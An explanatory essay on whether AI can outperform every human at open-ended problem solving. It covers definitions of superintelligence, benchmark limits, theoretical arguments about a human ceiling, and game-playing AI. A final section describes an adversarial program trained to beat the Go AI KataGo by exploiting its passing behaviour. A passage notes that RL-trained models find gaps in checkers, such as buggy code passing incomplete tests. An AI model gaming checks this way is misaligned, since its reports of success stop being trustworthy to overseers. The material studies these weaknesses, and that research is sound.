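# Whether AI Can Outperform Every Human at Open-Ended Problem Solving, and Why Exam Scores Cannot Show It

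## What it would mean to outperform every human

Superhuman artificial intelligence is AI that performs a task better than any person can. Chess programs have done so for years, and so have programs that predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Superintelligence usually means an AI system that surpasses people in nearly every field of thought. People have long asked whether anyone can build one, and a good deal of evidence has recently emerged. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics (precisely stated questions that nobody had yet answered). In the same year, the leading language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text, and now usually images, and answer requests in ordinary words) still miscounted objects in photographs.

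Whether that mixture amounts to outperforming humans depends on the task, the people in the comparison and the conditions under which both sides work. The term "superhuman" is therefore most useful when it means better than the best human at a named task, under stated limits of time, tools and cost.

### Three kinds of task

Chess is a bounded game with fixed rules, a known set of legal moves and an unambiguous result, so nobody needs to judge which side did better.

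An exam question has an answer that its author already knows. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from physics: what is the net force on a 2 kg object moving at a constant 3 metres per second? The answer is zero, because the velocity is not changing. A marker only has to compare each response with that answer, so a schoolchild and a Nobel laureate who both write zero earn the same mark. An exam-style benchmark is a fixed set of such questions, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly.

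An open-ended problem comes without a method and sometimes without a settled goal, and nobody knows how good the best possible answer would be. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this sort, proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI system gets $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1,000,000. The target is clear, but nobody can list all the possible moves or tell whether a better plan would have made more money. Morris and colleagues suspect that tasks like this, though hard to score, are closer to the work people value than traditional AI tests are.

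Open problems in mathematics leave only the method open. Nobody knows how to prove the theorem, but the statement is fixed and other people can check a proof. Solving such problems is strong evidence that a system can find methods, but weaker evidence that it can choose a worthwhile goal or do well where nobody can check the answer.

### Whom the system has to beat, and how

The lowest reasonable bar is an ordinary person's performance, and discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most mental tasks, usually start there. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage that a system outperforms. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing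 is compared with that of fluent, literate English speakers. The difference matters a great deal in specialised fields, where a system could know more organic chemistry than 99% of adults but less than almost any chemist.

Even a typical human is hard to define. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI researchers when machines would do most human professions as well as a "typical human", and one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. A separate question in the survey used a very different standard, machines far better than "every human in most professions".

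Beating the best human is harder to measure than beating the median. Burnell and colleagues note that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, and that the uncertainty around a sample's top score is hard to quantify. The best result among a thousand people depends heavily on which thousand are tested. Fields without championships usually have no recognized world champion to compare an AI against.

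No single person is the best at everything. A decathlete can outscore every specialist over ten events and still lose each event to someone. Similarly, an AI system could have a better all-round record than anyone alive and still lose to some expert at every task. To be better than every human at everything, it would have to beat the best person at each task.

Tools complicate the comparison further. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people may use them, including AI tools, and say the answer may need to differ for each task. They give the example of a self-driving car. Modern drivers have electronic safety aids, so a driver without any would be a poor standard for judging whether the car is safe enough. Burnell and colleagues set a minimum condition that people in the comparison get the same tools as the AI system. But if people had unlimited access to technology, Genewein, Franklin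 and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, they could first build a superintelligence and then have it do the task, so no machine could ever count as better than humans.

Changing the time or money allowed can also reverse a result. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) summarises Bostrom's distinction between a superintelligence that works like a faster human, one that works like a group of humans, and one that can do what humans cannot. A system that is only faster wins any contest with a short deadline, but might only draw if people had years. Giving both sides the same budget could favour either one. If one run of the system cost as much as a year of a specialist team's salaries, the fair opponent would be that team.

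*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and tools, and there is no agreed distribution of tasks or resource budget. This is a good objection to the phrase on its own, but a much weaker one to a claim that specifies the task, the people and the conditions.

### Definitions of superintelligence

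Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creative work in science. He compares it with individual people. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify as superintelligences on his account, because they are not intellects and they do many things worse than a single brain, even though they accomplish things no individual can. For instance, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 definition, which Müller and Bostrom quote, refers to "humans in virtually all domains of interest" without specifying which humans.

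Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis measures performance and the other separates narrow systems from general ones. Level 1 performance equals or slightly exceeds that of an unskilled human. Levels 2, 3 and 4 correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Level 5 system outperforms every human. The group classes the protein program AlphaFold and the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish as narrow systems at Level 5, and puts Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which both beat champions, at Level 4. A general system at Level 5 would be a superintelligence. A system counts as general if it can do most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The group declined to set the exact share of tasks required, but expected it to be very high and probably below 100%.

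Genewein and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, set a much higher bar. Their working definition is informal, though inspired by the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of average performance over all computable tasks. Under it, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so across virtually all domains of human activity, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, which stops them from building an AI to do the job. Their work adds up to hundreds of thousands of years of skilled labour, about the effort of an entire research field. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* also compares superintelligence with collective human expertise.

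It is reasonable to require AI to outperform organised groups, because they do most of the hardest intellectual work. A machine that beat every scientist one at a time might still add little to what a large laboratory can do. This standard is also far harder to test than one based on individuals, because nobody can run the human side of the experiment.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against all definitions that use human performance as the reference point, because human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised abilities. It proposes that researchers instead measure how quickly and efficiently a system acquires important new skills. That measure could be more useful to engineers, but it would not settle whether some person could still do the job better.

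### One system, several verdicts

A system might prove theorems better than any living mathematician but be unable to reliably count the coffee mugs in a photograph. If mathematics is its only strength, it is superhuman in one field but is not a superintelligence under any of these definitions. If it also far surpasses the best individual in every other field, and counting mugs is its one failure, the definitions disagree about whether it is a superintelligence. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives the strictest definition in the table below. In the language of game theory, it requires a superhuman general AI to outperform people in at least one game and never do worse than they do in any.

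| Definition | Is the system superintelligent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes | "Practically every field" leaves room for one lapse |
| Morris and colleagues | Probably | It outperforms everyone on most tasks, but fails one that people typically manage |
| Genewein and colleagues | Not on this evidence | It has beaten individuals, not large groups working for years |
| *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* | No | One task at which people do better rules it out |

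The "probably" is there because two of the grid's rules are in tension. Morris and colleagues rate a system by its performance over most tasks. But they also write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, one need only identify tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. Counting mugs is such a task. The first rule fits the rest of their paper better, since they observe that individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent.

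Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten components worth 10% each. A system must score 100% to count as AGI. Mathematics contributes at most 10%, which GPT-5 had already scored in 2025, so surpassing every mathematician would add nothing. The system would lose part of its 10% for visual processing because of the mugs, and would therefore fall short of a standard based on an educated adult even while beating the best specialists nearly everywhere.

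### The jagged profile

Real systems resemble the imaginary one more than one might expect. Their ability is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, a pattern researchers call jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the image to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

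*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed on all of sixteen attempts, four at each of four close variants of a question. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, and did well at counting objects, where models were weak.

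Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail at easy things in general. On the questions that survived screening, the average participant was right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues did not ask participants to succeed sixteen times in a row, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' reliability.

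The gap is much clearer on questions that require inference from a scene. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 522 questions about images and video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Twenty people scored 93.1%, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Reviewers had discarded any question on which people disagreed, which favours humans. The test also did not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which did better than its predecessor on the visual questions of Kelly and colleagues. Neither point seems large enough to account for a gap of about forty percentage points.

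It is less clear whether models share the same weak spots. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a picture of a person whose head faces the viewer while the eyes look left. Four leading models each answered three times that the person was looking at the viewer. But *HumanVQA* (2026) contains 518 visual questions that at least 85% of participants got right. Of these, all eleven strong models tested solved 261, and only two were missed by nine or more models. On that evidence, many failures are specific to particular models, and another model might catch them.

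### Terms of testing

Any judgment about such a system depends on tests, and a few terms describe how tests can mislead or how researchers make them more trustworthy.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. The model may then reproduce an answer without working it out, so Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a history quiz is a poor test of memory if the system taking it can search the internet.

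A test's ceiling is the highest score it can record, and the test cannot tell apart systems that reach it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, systems often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years of release. Full marks therefore cannot show whether a system equals the best human or far exceeds them.

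A harness is software that splits up a problem, calls a model repeatedly and checks the model's work. The same model can score very differently with and without one. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with a gain that came from the harness to concluding that a person has become more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, because that is what people will use.

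A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The check works equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. People must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind.

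## Theoretical arguments for and against a human ceiling

Nobody has proved whether machines can outperform people at every kind of problem. Theory is more useful for checking arguments that progress will stop near human level. Some of these arguments fail, and others hold only for certain kinds of task.

### A scale with no human mark on it

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence as its average success over every task that a computer could simulate. An agent here is anything that acts and receives feedback, whether a person or a program. The formula is:

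**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**, summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, described as a rule that picks the next action from everything observed so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that some program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale that never exceeds 1.
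- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's final score.

Suppose, using unrealistically small numbers, that the shortest program for one game is 10 bits long and for another 20 bits. The first game has a weight of 1/1,024 and the second about 1/1,000,000, so success at the simpler game counts roughly a thousand times as much.

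AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lower the weight of the rest. It then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward across all the hypotheses. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because an action that reveals something useful already has a higher expected reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none can do better on the weighted average.

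This mathematics refutes one argument for a ceiling, that human intelligence is a natural maximum, because the formula makes no reference to people. The result is much weaker as a forecast, because AIXI is incomputable, meaning that no program on any hardware can carry out its instructions exactly. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but for the simplest ones, computing power must grow very rapidly to produce steady gains.

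The score is also an average, so a higher score does not show that an agent beats the best human at each task. Many environments in E interest no one. K also depends on the language the programs are written in. Changing the language shifts K by at most a fixed amount. Theorists often ignore this shift, but Genewein and colleagues note that it may matter in practice.

Whether today's neural networks are getting closer to AIXI is an open question, but the way language models learn suggests they might be. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, and a good predictor is also a good compressor, because it needs to store only what it failed to predict. In theory, AIXI's predictor does both as well as anything can. Training a large model on internet text may therefore produce a rough, resource-limited version of that predictor, to which developers would have to add planning. Genewein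 and colleagues consider this argument incomplete and point out that current models are still weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

### What more computing power buys

A more practical argument compares brains with computers. People cannot upgrade their brains, but Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow with better hardware. A language model can read several books in seconds, and more computing power lets it think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet. A program can move to a better computer, and its owner can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. Copies can also share what they learn almost directly, whereas people have to put their ideas into words for others to interpret.

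Copying AI systems may matter most for research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but if an AI system could do the work, Genewein and colleagues reckon that its owner could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by diverting computing power from other jobs. Even a system no cleverer than one person could then outperform any human organisation at work that is easy to divide.

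Running more copies of a model, or running it faster, helps less when the hard part is knowing where to look. If each step of a problem offers ten options, a machine that is a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that brute force fails in almost every realistic field, and that most gains come from better ways of narrowing the search. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, and it is unclear whether they can gain as much from working together as people with different training do. Slow communication may even be an advantage. Lawrence, whom they cite, argues that people form compact, abstract ideas because they can communicate so little at a time, and that a machine with fast connections might never need to form them.

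### Tasks that are unlike chess

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be as transformative as electricity, but doubt that it will leave people far behind at most work. They describe the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan names three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and knowledge limits, as in medical research.

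Chess gives machines unusually large room to outperform people. Human players are reasonably good at judging complex positions, but as the blog Second Thoughts points out, games are so hard to predict that it still helps to explore thousands of lines of play, and brains are bad at that. This kind of calculation helps a novelist much less. It also does much less for someone looking for a cancer drug, because the facts they need are mostly ones nobody has discovered yet.

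The argument also involves irreducible error, which remains however good the reasoning is because chance affects the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that human forecasting of geopolitical events is already close to this limit, because forecasting requires fairly simple calculation and trained teams with simple software can extract almost all the useful information in the data.

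The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, the best possible average, and one who says 60% will average 0.22. If trained teams are usually within ten percentage points of the right probability, even a vastly more intelligent system could improve on their scores only slightly.

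*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast AI progress, accepts that some error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason why the limit should be at human level. In 1980 the best known forecasters were professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and the forecasting site Metaculus then developed better ways of combining many people's predictions. At each stage an observer could have mistaken the current record for the maximum. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the remaining room for improvement may be small.

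Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant a fixed number. Better polling leads to better forecasts, and so does better training. They also reject the idea that biology sets human ability. They argue that people are capable because they master tools, including AI, so progress in AI can improve human performance as well as AI performance.

The AI Futures Project seems to have the better argument about where the limit lies. Nobody can observe the true probability of a one-off event, so nobody can directly measure how close the best teams come to it. The point about tools is more persuasive, but it has to specify which tools people may use, because an AI cannot clearly outperform people who are allowed to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem in their forecasting prediction by allowing people only "simple automated tools".

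Genewein and colleagues discuss a different test, though they do not adopt it as their definition of superintelligence. The test compares an AI system working alone with the same system working with a large group of people. If the system performs virtually as well alone, human thinking adds virtually nothing to the task. The AI could pass or fail this test even though people can use the best AI available.

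Lin (2026) writes in *Intelligence as Infrastructure* that machines now do mathematics better than anyone who has ever lived, which makes mathematics like chess in this respect. Lin adds that many experimental scientists feel very differently about their own fields. One would expect this split from Narayanan's categories, since a proof requires no new facts about the physical world, while an experiment is done to find them.

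### Skill that training data can buy

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to treating skill as intelligence. His 2019 definition, quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system turns experience into skill at new tasks, given what was built in, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are. With unlimited training data, a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task. If two chess players are equally strong, but one has played a thousand games and the other a hundred million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition and would probably learn an unfamiliar game much faster.

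Chollet also holds that intelligence is tied to its environment. A human mind develops through a body, a language, schooling and a culture that has accumulated methods over centuries, and much of what people call intelligence lies in those surroundings. On this view, an extraordinarily powerful brain would achieve little in isolation, and a machine could not get far ahead by improving only its own design, because its surroundings would limit it.

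Both points are reasonable, but neither implies a ceiling at human level. Skill learned from many examples is still skill, and someone who needs a bridge design does not care how many examples the designer studied. Such skill falls short on problems for which few examples exist, so learning efficiency matters a great deal for open-ended work. As for surroundings, AI systems can read the same books as people and use much of the same software, so they inherit a large part of the culture that makes people capable.

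Machines still seem to need far more practice than people. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, while self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this long development as evidence of a speed limit, because developers could not safely let the cars learn faster. The AI Futures Project argues that the teenagers show fast learning is possible, and it sees no reason why future systems should not learn as efficiently as people, or more so.

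### Whether anything is generally intelligent

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that general intelligence is the wrong target because people do not have it. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and they fail to notice what they cannot do. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, who is good at chess only compared with other people. It is now fairly easy to write a program that plays far better.

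Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that nobody has enough of any of these. With finite memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The paper also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem shows that no learning or search method beats another on average when every possible problem counts equally. But almost all possible problems are patternless, so learning about one part of a problem doesn't help with the rest. The problems people care about do have patterns, and a method that exploits common patterns can do better on many of them. Similarly, the theorem doesn't apply to the Legg-Hutter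 score because the score gives simpler environments more weight.

The theorem therefore does not rule out a single system that outperforms people at everything they do. The paper's argument about limited resources is harder to dismiss, since a system that concentrates on one task will often beat a generalist of the same size. But a generalist could lose to specialised machines in every field and still beat every human. If people are as narrow as the paper maintains, much greater ability than theirs is possible.

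### Whether a model can exceed its authors

Another argument for a ceiling is that a language model learns to predict human writing, so it can at best match the people whose work it learned from. Even a perfect predictor, on this argument, would write like a human.

A model can exceed any individual whose writing it was trained on. No one person wrote the whole training set, so a model can know more chemistry than most lawyers and more law than most chemists. It can also learn to avoid mistakes that appear in its training data. If a hundred people each get a sum wrong 5% of the time, in different ways, the most common answer will almost always be right.

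Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. A hospital record might list a patient's symptoms and then give the result of a biopsy. The doctor copied the result from a laboratory report, but a model predicting it from the symptoms has to attempt a diagnosis. Perfect prediction would often require abilities that the author did not have.

A more serious version of the argument is that AI systems trained mainly on human writing may be confined to human ideas. Genewein and colleagues discuss this hypothesis, from their co-author Alexander Lerchner, as an "abstraction barrier". They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think such a model is highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. If the barrier exists, an individual system might recombine human ideas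 with superhuman speed and memory but rarely produce a fundamentally new one.

The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt that human text alone is enough, but it is not a fair test of today's systems, which do more than learn from text. Its standard is also very high, since no individual in Newton's time could have reached general relativity either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of work and experiment to develop it.

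Developers may run out of good human text later this decade. They cannot simply replace it with model-written text, because models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. To surpass the people who wrote its training text, a model needs a way to check which of its new ideas are right.

### Learning from a checker

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding results instead of giving it examples to imitate. It works best with a checker, meaning anything that can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. Software that verifies formal proofs is a checker, and so are the rules that determine who has won a game. The training repeats a short cycle:

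1. The model receives a problem without a solution and writes many different attempts.
2. The checker marks each attempt right or wrong.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones, and less likely to produce attempts like the failures.
4. The improved model moves on to harder problems, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts. In 5,000 attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Training on the successes might raise its rate to one in ten, and it would then be able to solve some other problems that it previously had almost no chance of solving.

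The model starts from human writing, but the cycle needs no human solutions after that. A proof that no person would have found gets the same reward as one from a textbook. AlphaZero surpassed people at chess and Go through a version of this process in which it played against itself. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar method for language models, in which a model uses extra computing time to improve its answers and developers then train its successor on the best ones.

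In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Whatever methods produced them, these proofs show that human text does not impose a ceiling on what models can prove.

Even with a perfect checker, the process can fail to start. If a model would succeed only once in a trillion attempts, it will produce only failures and have nothing to learn from. A problem that requires a radically new concept may be like this, which would make the abstraction barrier a real obstacle in practice. Developers can sometimes get around it by supplying a series of easier problems that lead up to the hard one, but somebody has to know what those problems are.

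A checker also rewards only what it checks. Proof software cannot distinguish an important theorem from a trivial one, and a program with serious errors can pass an incomplete set of tests. Stronger training makes the model more likely to find such gaps.

Many valuable tasks, such as writing a city's housing plan, produce work that no software can reliably judge. Developers can ask human judges, who can often recognise a better plan than they could have written, so their ratings can train a model to somewhat exceed their own ability. But quality stops improving once the judges can no longer distinguish a better plan from one that is merely more convincing. Using an AI model as the judge is cheaper, but its mistakes then become part of the training. Waiting to see how a plan works out avoids both problems, but a single result may take 20 years and will partly reflect luck.

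Developers need feedback that is plentiful, covers general intelligence and remains accurate above human level, and nobody knows how to provide it. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Without such feedback, AI systems that try to improve themselves may stall or even get worse. AI assistance could help human judges keep up, but it does not fully solve the problem. AI should therefore outperform people first in fields where checking is easy and reliable, and an advantage there is weak evidence about its ability in other fields.

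### Limits that bind any solver

Some problems are impossible for every computer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel had already shown that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a program leaves some true statements unprovable. These results would give people an advantage only if brains could do things that computers cannot. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate, but most researchers assume otherwise.

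Other problems are solvable in principle but take far too long. For chess on boards of any size, with no limit on the length of a game, mathematicians have proved that the time needed to work out who wins from a given position grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. Unlike many other claims of difficulty, this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture. Even so, a proven limit of this kind does not rule out superhuman performance, because it applies to perfect solutions in the worst case, and chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly.

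Noise and missing information matter more in everyday problems. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors in next month's forecast. A more intelligent forecaster could use the available measurements better but could not recover information that no instrument recorded.

Experiments also take time. Suppose a ten-year drug project consists of two years of thinking and eight years of growing cells, treating patients and waiting for results. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need eight years. It could save more time by choosing better experiments or by replacing some of them with simulations. But Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate complex living organisms or whole economies precisely enough to do without real trials.

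None of these limits is at human level, and Genewein and colleagues caution that such limits rarely show whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible. But noise and slow experiments can greatly reduce the benefit of greater intelligence, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for medicine and politics than for mathematics.

### Predictions on which the two sides differ

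The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarises the views of people who expect superintelligence soon. They think AI will automate most AI research within a few years, and that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. They expect radical changes to the world shortly afterwards.

The AI Futures Project holds a view of this kind. It disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, including on some fairly specific predictions that both sides made in 2025.

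| Subject | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting geopolitical events | AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools | AI can probably do better than the best human teams, though perhaps not by much |
| Persuading people to act against their own interests | AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people | The most persuasive people so far are unlikely to mark the limit |
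| AI that improves AI | It will not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove outside obstacles | It will begin within two to ten years and make most supposed limits on AI irrelevant |

The first two are the easiest to test, because they name a task and the people AI has to beat. The third is harder to judge. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, possibly from self-improving AI. A sudden leap in capability would therefore count against his expectations, but he has already allowed that the framework would not apply after one.

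In an online note, Narayanan makes a more testable prediction about work. He predicts that even if AI could do every task in most cognitive jobs, there would be no sudden change. People would still handle the work that connects those tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. If he is right, adding skilled people to a team of AI systems should keep improving its results on open-ended problems. That benefit should shrink towards zero if the people who expect superintelligence are right.

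## Matches in games with fixed rules

Games provided the first clear cases of machines beating the best humans at something difficult. Both sides play by the same rules, the score is public and the strongest players are well known, so it is fairly easy to decide whom a machine has to beat.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them with a formula that its engineers had written and tuned by hand. It needed 480 custom chips, so Newman (2025) suggests in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* that Kasparov was in effect playing a large team. The free program Stockfish can now beat Magnus Carlsen while running on a laptop.

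Deep Blue's method did not work for Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Go has far more possible moves per turn than chess, and nobody could write a good formula for judging which side is ahead. AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, instead learned to judge positions, first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

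AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, applied the same approach to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting with only the rules. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero's advantage came from a better choice of which positions to examine. Stockfish's developers have since added a neural network too.

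### How tree search and self-play work

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues studied it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). It learns much as AlphaZero does. For any position, the main outputs of its neural network are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning.

Tree search uses both outputs to look ahead. The program starts from the current position and follows a promising line of play until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network estimates the chance of winning from there, and the program uses the estimate to update its rating of each move along the line. It then starts again, favouring moves that have done well or that it has hardly tried. Each pass is called a visit. After hundreds or thousands of visits, the program usually plays the move it has visited most.

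In self-play, the program plays both sides of a game and learns from the result. Suppose the network gives a move only a 5% probability, but the search finds that the move wins a large group of stones six turns later and directs most of its visits there. Training then adjusts the network to give that move a higher probability. It also adjusts the network's estimates of the chance of winning to fit how the games ended. The next search starts with better estimates and finds still better moves, so the program keeps improving without human instruction.

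AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in about nine hours. This was possible because the rules of chess determine exactly what position follows from any move, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Practice requires only computing power, and a lost game does no harm. The rules also provide a reliable way to check results, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

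### Why a match has no human ceiling

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the share of the points that each player will take, with a draw counting as half a point:

**E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))**

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the player's expected score per game. E is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, when the player leads by 400 points, and 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, when the player leads by 800.

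Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the human record. Stockfish is rated roughly 3600 on computer rating lists, which would give it about 98% of the points against Carlsen at his peak. The comparison is approximate because the computer ratings come almost entirely from games between programs.

Anyone can also run the formula backwards and turn a match score into an estimated lead.

| Match | Share of points | Estimated lead |
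|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997 | 58% | About 60 points |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 80% | About 240 points |
| AlphaZero against Stockfish, published 2018 | 57% | About 50 points |
| AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo, published 2017 | 100% | Too large to estimate |

The first two estimates are very rough, since a single different result would have changed them greatly. The third is much firmer, and it measures a lead over a program that was already far stronger than any person. Matches can still compare two chess programs that both beat every human, and the ratings keep rising, whereas an exam cannot separate two systems that both get full marks.

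A single match can still be too one-sided to measure the full gap between two players, as the 100–0 result shows, but adding opponents of intermediate strength solves that. The only real limit on the measurement is perfect play. Chess programs may be getting close to it, since organisers of computer tournaments now start games from lopsided openings to avoid a long series of draws.

### The Go program that experts learned to beat

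A rating expresses strength as a single number, so if one player is stronger than a second, and the second is stronger than a third, the first should usually beat the third. Wang and colleagues trained a program that is an exception to this. It beats KataGo almost every time but loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo is far stronger than the best professionals.

The adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats. It could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies, and was rewarded for any strategy that beat this one opponent. It started by playing random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo and faced stronger ones as it improved.

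Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the rules that computer programs use. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. One could dismiss these wins as a scoring technicality, and a simple rule against passing too early stopped the attack.

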